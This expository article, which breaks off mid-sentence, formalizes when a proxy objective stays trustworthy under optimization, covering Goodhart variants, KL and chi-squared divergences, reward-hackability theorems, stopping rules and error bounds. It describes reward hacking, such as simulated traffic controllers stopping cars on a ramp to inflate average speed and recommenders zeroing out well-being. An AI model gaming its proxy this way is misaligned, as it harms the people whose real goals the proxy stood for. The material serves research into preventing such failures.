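# Formalizing the region where a proxy objective stays trustworthy

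## What it means for a proxy to hold only in some region

A proxy objective is a measurable score that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. Universities use citation counts to judge the quality of research, and video sites use minutes watched to judge whether viewers are satisfied. Engineers who train AI systems also use proxies, since a training algorithm needs a number to maximize. The usual problem with proxies is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. It is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

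Many proxies work well for familiar behaviour and moderate optimisation and fail only beyond that, so the law is too strong if read literally. Researchers in AI safety have tried to formalise this by stating where a proxy works and keeping the system there. Their proposals include limits on how far a system may drift from ordinary behaviour, quantilizers (agents that pick at random from the better-scoring share of a trusted set of options) and impact measures (penalties on how much an agent changes the world). These proposals all use the same small set of terms.

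### Speed and commutes

Suppose a city wants shorter commutes and lets a computer drive some of the cars on its highway. The true objective is what the designers actually want, a low total commute time. The computer cannot measure that directly, so the designers give it a proxy, average speed. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tested this proxy in a traffic simulator and found that higher average speed went with shorter commutes as long as the computer-driven cars followed a standard model of human driving.

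A policy is a rule, possibly random, that says what an agent does in each situation. The model of human driving is the base policy in this example, and the mix of situations and actions that it produces is the base distribution. More generally, a base distribution is any distribution over actions or outcomes on which somebody has reason to think the proxy accurate on average. For behaviour that unfolds over time, the natural distribution to look at is the occupancy measure, the share of time that a policy $\pi$ spends in each state $s$ taking each action $a$, with later moments counting for less:

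$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big]$$

Here $\gamma$, a number below one, sets how quickly later time steps lose weight. A policy's score on any reward is the average of that reward under $\mu_\pi$.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when the computer maximizes average speed, using neural networks of different sizes. Small networks learned to merge from the on-ramp with little disturbance to the other cars. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there. Merging slows the many cars already on the highway, so blocking it raises the average. To use invented numbers, if 100 cars all travel at 50 km/h, the mean is 50. If 10 of them stop on the ramp and their drivers never get to work, while the other 90 speed up to 60, the proxy rises to 54.

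The proxy's formula stayed the same throughout, but the behaviour shifted to something human drivers almost never do. Optimization pressure is how far selection for the proxy has moved behaviour away from the base distribution. Pan and colleagues use a related idea, optimization power, which is the effective range of policies an agent can search, as set by factors such as model size and training time. A huge network that imitates human drivers has a lot of optimization power but puts no optimization pressure on the proxy.

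A strong correlation on the base distribution does not establish that a proxy stays trustworthy under maximization. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the correlation describes observed outcomes, while maximization compares the consequences of policies, including policies nobody has run.

### Four ways to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways a proxy can fail. In the regressional variant, selecting the highest proxy score also selects for error that inflates the score, so the chosen option is worse than its score suggests. In the extremal variant, selection pushes the world into unusual states where the relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, the optimizer intervenes on the proxy and breaks the link that made it informative. In the adversarial variant, another agent with its own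 goals manipulates the proxy or exploits its use for selection.

A boundary suits the extremal variant best, because that failure occurs in a particular region. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the data used to train a reward model (a network that predicts which answer people will prefer), the model may learn that longer is better without limit, and that rule fails once answers grow longer than any in the data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same failure in current systems, where strong optimization pushes outputs into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered.

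A boundary is the wrong tool for the regressional variant, because the disappointment occurs at every level of optimization pressure. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the standard remedy, a Bayesian estimate that discounts high scores in advance. This works only if the calculation is feasible and the prior describes the world reasonably well.

The causal variant is a mixed case. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain. A boundary can detect this if it applies to what happens after the intervention, but not if it applies to umbrella-carrying alone. Umbrellas on dry days are rare in ordinary life, so a policy that produces many of them has left the base distribution.

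Adversarial failures are the hardest to exclude by setting a boundary. Limiting departures from normal behaviour makes a search less likely to find a rare, manipulative option, but people who respond to the proxy change what normal behaviour is. In the (possibly legendary) story behind the "cobra effect", a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras, so a boundary based on how cobra hunters behaved before the bounty would have been out of date. Demski and Garrabrant add that an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over. They suggest that the variants tend to appear in roughly this order as optimization grows stronger: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial.

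### Imperfect correlation does not make a boundary

The regressional variant is worth working through, because it shows what an imperfect proxy does when nothing else is wrong. Measure both the proxy $U$ and the true objective $V$ in standard deviations from their averages under the base distribution, and suppose that they are jointly normal with correlation $r > 0$. Then

$$V = rU + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z,$$

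where $Z$ is noise with mean zero, independent of $U$. Pick an option whose proxy score is $u$ standard deviations above average and the noise averages out:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U=u] = ru.$$

With $r = 0.8$, the top 1% of options by proxy score average 2.67 standard deviations on the proxy and 2.13 on the true objective. The top 0.01% average 3.96 and 3.17. Selecting a hundred times more strictly adds only about one standard deviation on the true objective, and the true gain is always a fifth smaller than the proxy gain. But a higher proxy score never means a lower true score on average, at any value of $u$. Gao and colleagues derive the same result for a proxy that equals the true score plus independent normal noise. In raw units, the fraction of a high proxy score that reflects the true score is the variance of the true score divided by the total variance, which is $r^2$, or 64% here. They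 conclude that a true score that rises and then falls, as theirs did, needs some other explanation.

In this example, a falling correlation between the proxy and the true objective does not mean that the proxy is about to fail. The correlation is 0.8 overall, but 0.38 within the top 1% and 0.29 within the top 0.01%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that with normal error it goes to zero, though extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign because the true objective still rises without limit. They show that this also holds when the error is not independent of the true objective, as long as the two are jointly normal and the true objective varies more than the error.

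The forum post *Constructing Goodhart* describes an attempt to build a simple model in which optimizing a proxy ends up worse than not optimizing at all. Under a wide variety of assumptions, a proxy made of the goal plus unrelated noise did not produce this result. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the correlation between proxy and goal turns negative among the top scorers. So a boundary has to come from something beyond imperfect correlation, such as the shape of the error or a trade-off that the proxy leaves out.

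### Measuring how far behaviour has moved

Write $q(x)$ for the probability of an outcome under the base distribution and $p(x)$ for its probability under the optimized policy. The density ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ is how many times more likely the outcome has become. Two common measures of distance average this ratio in different ways. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio under the optimized policy, and the chi-squared divergence is the average density ratio itself, minus one:

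$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}, \qquad \chi^2(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} - 1.$$

The KL and chi-squared divergences are both zero when the two distributions are the same. To see how they differ, suppose the highway has only two outcomes, ramp open and ramp blocked, and the optimized policy blocks the ramp 10% of the time. If human drivers block it 1% of the time, the density ratio is 10 for a blocked ramp and 0.9/0.99, about 0.91, for an open one. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 0.1 × log 10 + 0.9 × log 0.91, or about 0.14. The chi-squared divergence is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.91 − 1, or about 0.82. The table gives both divergences for drivers who block the ramp less and less often.

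| Ramp blocked, base policy | Ramp blocked, optimized policy | Density ratio, blocked ramp | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 0.60 | 99.8 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 1.06 | 9,999.8 |

From the top row to the bottom, KL grows about sevenfold and chi-squared about twelve-thousandfold. If human drivers never blocked the ramp, both would be infinite. A cap on chi-squared also caps KL, because KL is never more than $\log(1+\chi^2)$ (*On Relations Between the Relative entropy and χ²-Divergence, Generalizations and Applications*, 2020). But a cap on KL does not cap chi-squared. In the bottom row, KL is still near 1 even though the policy spends a tenth of its time somewhere the base policy spends only a millionth.

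### Drawing the region

A region can be defined as a set of outcomes. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The relation between the reading and storm damage changes at that speed, so the rule is to trust readings up to the threshold. This rule is simple to apply, but it requires knowing the threshold in advance.

A region can also be a set of distributions, where we trust any policy whose overall behaviour stays within some divergence of the base. This removes the need to list bad outcomes, but it means tolerating a few of them. Language-model training often defines the region this way. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe the usual KL limit as a way of staying where the objective is accurate enough.

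The crudest way to define the region is to set a single limit on optimization pressure. For best-of-$n$ sampling, where a model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy ranks highest, Gao and colleagues compute the pressure as a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for a thousand answers. The proxy score doesn't show when optimization has gone too far, because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes, the best achievable score never falls as the allowed distance grows. A limit that is safe for one method also may not be safe for another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling to reach similar results, and they point out that a small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour a great deal while keeping the KL divergence small.

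However the region is defined, the reliable region is distinct from the certified region. The reliable region is the set of policies for which a gain in the proxy comes with a gain in the true objective. It doesn't depend on what anyone assumes, and nobody can identify it without access to the true objective. The certified region is the part of the reliable region that a stated assumption is enough to guarantee. If the assumption is false, the guarantee no longer holds.

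The gap between the reliable region and the certified region can be large even in the most favourable case. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee that assumes only a correlation of $r$ between the proxy and the true objective on the base distribution. The true objective must rise if the proxy's gain, in standard deviations, exceeds $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$. In the jointly normal example with $r = 0.8$, suppose the optimized policy favours high-scoring options, shifting the whole distribution of proxy scores up by $t$ standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence is then $e^{t^2}-1$, and the guarantee holds only up to a $t$ of about 1.3. The true objective keeps rising by 0.8 standard deviations for each unit of $t$, so all of these policies are in the reliable region, but only those below that threshold are in the certified one. The guarantee is still no more conservative than its assumption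 requires. At $t = 1.5$, the true gain in the normal case is 1.2 standard deviations, but a different true objective with the same correlation on the same base distribution would lose 0.3 from the same change in behaviour.

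## Why an imperfect proxy eventually misleads, and where the turn comes

The correlation guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues compares an optimized policy only with the base policy. A designer might hope for more, namely a proxy that never puts any two policies in the wrong order, so that an optimizer could push on it without limit and by any route. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a proxy exists. Write $J_U(\pi)$ for a policy's average score on the proxy and $J_V(\pi)$ for its average score on the true objective. The two are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

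$$J_U(\pi) < J_U(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_V(\pi) > J_V(\pi').$$

If the set contains no such pair, they are unhackable. Ties on one side are harmless.

### Proxies that never reverse a ranking

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth one point to the owner, but the proxy gives points only for the attic and the bedroom. The robot can clean or leave each room, so it has eight policies, and the proxy never reverses the owner's ranking of any two of them. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning just the other two rooms, which is worth one point more to the owner.

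Even the two-room proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time, while another cleans only the attic, 50% of the time. The second policy scores higher on the proxy (0.5 against 0.4) but lower on the true objective (0.5 against 1.4).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case. Over all random policies, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. The reason is that a policy's score is linear in its occupancy measure. Each reward therefore has a direction in the space of occupancy measures along which its score rises fastest. Let $u$ and $v$ be arrows of length one in the proxy's direction and the true objective's direction, with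 an angle $\varphi$ between them. A small step along $u-v$ changes the two scores in proportion to

$$(u-v)\cdot u = 1-\cos\varphi, \qquad (u-v)\cdot v = -(1-\cos\varphi).$$

If the angle between the proxy and the true objective is above zero, however small, then a step exists that raises the proxy and lowers the true objective, provided the set of policies leaves room to take it.

Many restricted sets of policies still leave room for the proxy to mislead. Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds for policies within a fixed margin of the best proxy score, and for nearly deterministic policies. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later summary of the work on the Alignment Forum, adds policies sufficiently close to a given base policy. If the base policy takes every action at least occasionally, then every neighbourhood of it, however small, contains a policy that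 scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true objective. A boundary based only on distance from the base policy therefore cannot guarantee that the proxy stays trustworthy. The guarantee must also require enough proxy gain to justify the distance, as Laidlaw and colleagues' inequality does.

When the set of policies is finite, switching between them may never raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a finite set, every true objective has a useful unhackable proxy. They gradually rotate the true reward towards one that would reverse the order of some pair of policies. Just before the reversal the two policies tie, and the reward that ties them is a safe proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' occupancy measures do not all lie on one line. Along a line,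 a linear score can only rise, fall or stay constant, so a proxy must agree completely with the true reward, disagree completely or be useless. The occupancy measures of two policies always lie on a line, so the theorem needs at least three policies.

The finite case offers little practical help. According to the Alignment Forum summary, it works by altering the true reward very slightly, so the designer would need to know the true reward almost exactly. In an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that a proxy could give equal value to only one pair of policies without becoming constant.

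They acknowledge that their definition is strict. It counts a policy with a low proxy score and a high true score as evidence against the proxy, even if no optimizer would find that policy. For example, they remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Hackability means that a misordered pair exists. To show that an optimizer will encounter one, we also need assumptions about its environment.

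### When the proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) adds scarcity. In its model, a list of attributes describes the state of the world, and people want more of each. The proxy depends on only some of these attributes. A cost function that rises with every attribute limits which combinations are feasible, and each attribute has a minimum value.

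If optimization converges, it converges to a state where every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum. If one of these attributes were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy's value, so the state could not have been the proxy's maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender system that has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality. Suppose that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, that no attribute can go below zero, and that the optimizer treats revenue and engagement alike, and diversity and well-being alike.

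| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Turn | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Where the turn comes depends on what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity, the utility that an attribute yields per unit of resource spent on it. Here an attribute at level $s$ has sensitivity $1/(2s)$. At the start that is 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for diversity, so shifting resources to revenue raises utility. When all four attributes are at level 5, their sensitivities all equal 0.1, and any further shift to revenue loses more utility than it gains.

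They also prove that if the proxy covers the most sensitive attributes and the optimizer wastes nothing, every proxy gain within some neighbourhood of the starting state is a true gain. The condition about waste is essential because an optimizer that could destroy large amounts of diversity for a little revenue would do harm from the first step.

Proving that optimizing any incomplete proxy must eventually lower true utility requires a condition on the true utility function. For any level of utility, the set of states that have at least that much utility and that the cost function permits, ignoring the floors, must be compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the cost limit or has low utility. Diminishing returns can ensure this, for example when utility's sensitivity to each attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute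 grows and costs keep rising at some minimum rate. If the condition holds, optimization eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level, provided the floor for some omitted attribute is low enough.

### A philosopher's objection

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Sven Neth, 2026) accepts the result about floors but argues that compactness is the wrong condition. In its example, the world has two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can go below zero. The feasible states satisfy $2^x+2^y\le 20$, true utility is $x+y$, and the proxy is $x$ alone. Maximizing the proxy leads to about $x=4.25$, $y=0$, where utility is about 4.25. That is a loss from a start at $(3,3)$, where utility is 6, but a slight gain from a start at $(2,2)$, where it is 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it is too weak a condition to distinguish starts where maximizing the proxy lowers utility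 from starts where it raises utility.

Overoptimization can still occur in the second case. If the optimizer raises $x$ first, utility climbs to 6 at $(4,2)$ and then falls to 4.25 as the optimizer reduces beauty. The designers would have done better to stop there, but they are no worse off than if they had never started.

Compactness is also too strong a condition, because it fails for any utility function with a lower limit. For example, passing $x+y$ through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 leaves every comparison between states the same. The proxy does the same damage as before, but compactness no longer holds.

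Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds when every truly best state keeps at least one omitted attribute above its floor. The proxy's maximum then cannot be the true maximum. Actual Balance requires some omitted attribute to start above its floor, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor to be worse than the starting state. If it holds, optimization that reaches the proxy's maximum leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Actual Balance gives the right result for both starting states, holding from $(3,3)$ and failing from $(2,2)$.

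However, Actual Balance is a stronger condition than the argument needs. In the recommender example, a state with no diversity could have a utility of 17.3 if the other three attributes shared the resources equally. That is above the starting value of 16, and the same is true of a state with no well-being, so Actual Balance fails. Yet optimizing the proxy still lowers utility to 14.1. It would be enough to require that states with *all* omitted attributes at their floors are worse than the start, since optimizing the proxy leads to such a state.

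It is easy to confuse a result that is worse than the best achievable with one that is worse than the starting point. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) model an AI agent that divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, only some of which its evaluators measure. They prove that the result is worse than the best achievable, but it could still improve throughout training.

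Neth's conditions also concern only the end of the process, so they do not show where the turn comes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell locate the turn and suggest that people choose a new proxy as sensitivities change. Neth objects that measuring sensitivities means measuring true utility, and that people use proxies because they cannot measure it.

### Policies as points, rewards as directions

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the turn without assuming that the proxy omits anything. It treats each policy as a point, given by its occupancy measure. With finitely many states and actions, these points fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. The policies on each face never take a particular action in a particular state.

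A reward is a direction in this space, once we discard the part of it that no policy can affect. We can then measure how wrong a proxy is by the angle between its direction and the true objective's. The angle is zero exactly when the two rank all policies identically, which is the safe case in Skalse and colleagues' theorem.

Suppose an optimizer always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the polytope, it moves straight along the proxy's direction, and the true objective also rises if the angle between the two objectives is below 90 degrees. Eventually the optimizer reaches a face it can't pass through. It then follows the proxy's direction projected onto that face, which may lower the true objective.

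A driving example with invented scores shows the mechanism in two dimensions. Suppose a car spends half its time on the highway and half on the ramp, regardless of its policy. Let $x$ be the probability that it keeps pace with traffic on the highway, and $y$ the probability that it waits on the ramp. The policies form a unit square. The proxy, average speed, is $2x+y$. The true objective is $3x-y$, because waiting on the ramp makes commutes longer. The angle between the directions $(2,1)$ and $(3,-1)$ is 45 degrees.

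The optimizer starts in the middle of the square, at the policy that acts at random, and moves along $(2,1)$ until it reaches $x=1$. The car now always keeps pace, so $x$, which is a probability, cannot increase further. The only way left to raise the proxy is to wait on the ramp more often, so the path turns and runs straight up the side of the square. The last column of the table gives a different true objective, $x+3y$, which is also 45 degrees from the proxy but on the other side. It describes a city where waiting on the ramp shortens commutes.

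| Point on the path | Proxy, $2x+y$ | True objective, $3x-y$ | Other possible true objective, $x+3y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Reaches the side, (1, 0.75) | 2.75 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Proxy maximum, (1, 1) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Hitting a face is not always harmful, as the last column shows. According to Karwowski and colleagues, the true objective can start to fall only if its angle to the proxy is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the face. In the example, those angles are 45 and 27 degrees. The second angle shrinks with each new face the path meets, so later turns are riskier. With many faces there can be many turns, but for some simpler families of policies controlled by a single parameter, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that the true objective changes direction at most once.

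A small angle makes a fall less likely but does not limit its size. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a similar geometry, in which an agent can reach a final goal by way of an intermediate one. Reaching the final goal brings a large reward but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a long time. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the intermediate goal, the best policy under the proxy is to stay at that goal forever.

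To see how often the true objective turns downward, Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests in small simulated environments. These included grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff to avoid, branching trees, and environments with random transitions between up to 512 states. For each true reward, they drew a second reward at random and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. The true objective ended below its peak in 19.3% of the tests, counting drops of any size, and small drops were much more common than large ones. This rate depends on how they generated the proxies, so it is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail. Proxies at a wider angle to the true reward tended to produce larger drops and earlier peaks, which is more informative than the overall rate.

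### Stopping before the turn

Suppose the designers do not know the true objective but can say that its angle to the proxy is at most $\theta$. A step at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy could then be at an angle of up to $\varphi+\theta$ to the true objective, and the true score falls if that exceeds 90 degrees. The step is safe for every possible true objective only if $\cos\varphi \ge \sin\theta$. Since $\cos\varphi$ determines how much proxy score the step gains per unit of distance, the optimizer can check this without seeing the true objective. Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which the next step would have

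$$\frac{J_U(\pi_{i+1})-J_U(\pi_i)}{\lVert \mu_{i+1}-\mu_i\rVert} < \sin\theta\,\lVert U\rVert,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the policy's occupancy measure and $\lVert U\rVert$ is the length of the proxy's direction. In the driving example, with distances measured on the square, that length is 2.24 and $\theta$ is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 1.58. The first leg gains 2.24 per unit of distance and the second only 1, so the rule halts the car at the side of the square, where $3x-y$ peaks.

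Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee has the same form. Replacing $\cos\theta$ with the correlation $r$, and distance with the square root of the chi-squared divergence, turns the safety condition into their inequality. But the chi-squared divergence gives more weight to shifts toward states and actions that are rare under the base policy, while Karwowski and colleagues' distance weights all states and actions equally.

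If the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, which holds for steepest ascent, the rule guarantees that no other policy on the path has a better worst-case true score, over all the objectives within the angle, than the one it selects. In the tests, the rule prevented every drop.

It does so by being pessimistic, which can sacrifice true reward. If the true objective is $x+3y$, stopping at the side of the square loses 0.75 points with no benefit. In the tests, the average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% in the random environments to about 44% in the cliff grids. The median loss in the random environments was close to zero, so a minority of cases accounts for most of the loss there. Karwowski and colleagues also give an upper bound on the shortfall from the best policy. With rewards scaled to length one, the bound is the diameter of the polytope minus $\cos\theta$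 times the distance travelled. It is loose, allowing a loss of 3.2 points in the driving example, where the actual loss is 0.75.

If the designers set $\theta$ too high, they stop too soon, and if they set it too low, the guarantee no longer holds. In the driving example, a bound of 20 degrees would let the car continue to the corner, and the true objective would fall. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the way the proxy was learned, or from a limited number of expensive expert judgements of the true reward.

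Records of ordinary behaviour may not be enough to show that the angle is below 90 degrees. Suppose human drivers never wait on the ramp. Their trips could show that keeping pace is worth 3 points, but not what waiting is worth. The true objective could then be $3x+cy$ for any number $c$, and its angle to the proxy could be anything up to 117 degrees. Because the angle may exceed 90 degrees, even the first step might do harm, and no stopping rule can exclude that possibility.

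## How much hidden error can grow when behaviour shifts

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule requires a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true objective, and records of ordinary behaviour may not supply one. Another approach leaves the direction of the error open and limits how large its average can become. Write the error as $X = U - V$, the amount by which the proxy overstates the true objective for a given outcome, with both in the same units. When behaviour moves from the base distribution $q$ to an optimized distribution $p$,

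$$\mathbb{E}_p[V]-\mathbb{E}_q[V] = \big(\mathbb{E}_p[U]-\mathbb{E}_q[U]\big) - \big(\mathbb{E}_p[X]-\mathbb{E}_q[X]\big).$$

The designers can measure the proxy's gain but not the growth of the error. If they can find an upper bound on that growth, every policy whose proxy gain exceeds the bound belongs to the certified region.

### Three ceilings on the mean error

The density ratio $p/q$ averages one under the base distribution, so the growth of the mean error is a covariance:

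$$\mathbb{E}_p[X]-\mathbb{E}_q[X] = \mathrm{Cov}_q\!\left(X,\ \frac{p}{q}\right).$$

The mean error grows only if the optimizer favours outcomes that the proxy overstates. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to predict how much reward a language model can gain from training, based only on samples from the untrained version. To limit the covariance without seeing the error, designers need to know something about the error under the base distribution.

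The least demanding thing to know is an average cost. Let $c(x)$ be the overstatement where the proxy overstates and zero elsewhere. If no outcome becomes more than $B$ times as likely, then

$$\mathbb{E}_p[c] = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,c(x) \le B\,\mathbb{E}_q[c].$$

Picking at random from the top 1% of the base distribution makes each of those outcomes 100 times as likely, so the average hidden error can grow at most a hundredfold. It grows that much if all of the error lies in the top 1%. Quantilizers rely on this bound.

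The bound requires the error to be non-negative. Suppose the error is +990 for one outcome in a hundred and −10 for the rest. The average error is zero, so a bound of a hundred times the average is also zero, but selecting only the outcomes with the +990 error raises the average to 990.

If the designers also know the error's standard deviation $\sigma$ under the base distribution, they can use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of the density ratio is $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which gives

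$$\mathbb{E}_p[X]-\mathbb{E}_q[X] \le \sigma\sqrt{\chi^2(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

*Scalable Information Inequalities for Uncertainty Quantification* (2016) lists this as the Chapman–Robbins bound. When only the top 1% of outcomes are selected, the density ratio is 100 on those outcomes and zero elsewhere, so the chi-squared divergence is 99 and the mean error can grow by up to 9.95 standard deviations. The error reaches this limit if it has one value inside the top 1% and a single lower value outside.

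*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses a closely related bound that needs only the root-mean-square error. The bound multiplies this error by $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, which is exactly 10 here.

The KL divergence gives a much lower ceiling, but it requires knowledge of the error's tails. Let $m$ be the mean error under the base distribution, and for any $k>0$ define a tilted distribution that favours large errors, $q_k(x) \propto q(x)\,e^{k(X(x)-m)}$. No KL divergence is negative, and writing out $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_k)\ge 0$ gives

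$$k\,\big(\mathbb{E}_p[X]-m\big) \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) + \log \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[e^{k(X-m)}\right].$$

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2020) also uses as a starting point for bounds on a change in an average. It is useful only if the exponential average on the right is finite. A common assumption is that the error is sub-Gaussian, meaning that the logarithm on the right is at most $k^2\sigma^2/2$ for every $k$. Loosely, its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Dividing by $k$ and choosing the $k$ that makes the right-hand side smallest, $\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}/\sigma$, gives

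$$\mathbb{E}_p[X]-\mathbb{E}_q[X] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

For the top 1% the KL divergence is $\log 100$, about 4.6, so the mean error can grow by at most 3.03 times $\sigma$, which is the standard deviation if the error is normal. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the same inequality for the reward of a language model. The proof extends to somewhat heavier "sub-gamma" tails, which lie between normal and exponential ones, but the bound then has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence.

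The table compares the ceilings as selection gets stricter. Its last column shows how much a normally distributed error grows when the optimizer selects on the error alone, which is the worst case.

| Share selected | Density-ratio cap (multiple of mean cost) | Chi-squared (standard deviations) | KL, sub-Gaussian error (standard deviations) | Worst case for a normal error (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
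| Top 10% | 10 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | 100 | 9.95 | 3.03 | 2.67 |
| Top 0.01% | 10,000 | 100 | 4.29 | 3.96 |

The KL ceiling can certify a true gain under stronger selection than the chi-squared ceiling can. Take the earlier example in which the proxy is the true score plus independent normal noise and the correlation is 0.8. If the proxy's standard deviation is 1, the error's is 0.6. Selecting the top 1% raises the mean proxy score by 2.67. By the KL bound, the mean error grows by at most 1.82, so the true gain is at least 0.85. The actual gain is 1.71. The chi-squared ceiling on error growth is 5.97, which is more than the whole proxy gain, so it can't certify any true gain at this level of selection. It can certify one when selecting the top 20%, but not the top 10%.

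How the error is spread across outcomes affects which of the other two bounds is lower. Suppose one outcome in a hundred has an error of 1 and the rest have none. Both bounds then limit the average error after selecting the top 1% to at most 1. If instead one outcome in 100,000 has an error of 1,000, the average error under the base distribution is still 0.01, so the density-ratio bound is still 1. But the standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 3.2, which raises the chi-squared bound to about 31.5. The density-ratio bound is therefore much lower when errors are rare and severe, which is a reason to cap the density ratio directly.

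The method of selection matters too. Best-of-100 sampling and a random pick from the top 1% both make some outcomes up to 100 times as likely, but best-of-100 raises probabilities gradually as the proxy score increases. Mroueh's bound for its chi-squared divergence, $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, is 49, compared with 99 for the random pick. The mean error can then grow by up to 7.0 standard deviations with best-of-100 and up to 9.95 with the random pick.

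### When the same observation comes to mean something else

These ceilings assume that each outcome has the same error before and after the shift, and only its frequency changes. That is reasonable if an "outcome" includes everything that matters about what happened. In practice, designers often compare distributions of recorded features, and an optimizer can change unrecorded ones, so the same recorded features can have a different error after the shift.

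Learning theorists have studied a version of this problem called domain adaptation. A spam filter trained on one group's email, for example, may have to work for a new user whose messages nobody has labelled. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a class $H$ of yes-or-no classifiers, a source domain $S$ with plenty of labels, and a target domain $T$ with few or none. Each domain has its own distribution of inputs and its own rule for the correct labels. If $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the error rates of a classifier $h$ in the two domains, then for every $h$ in the class

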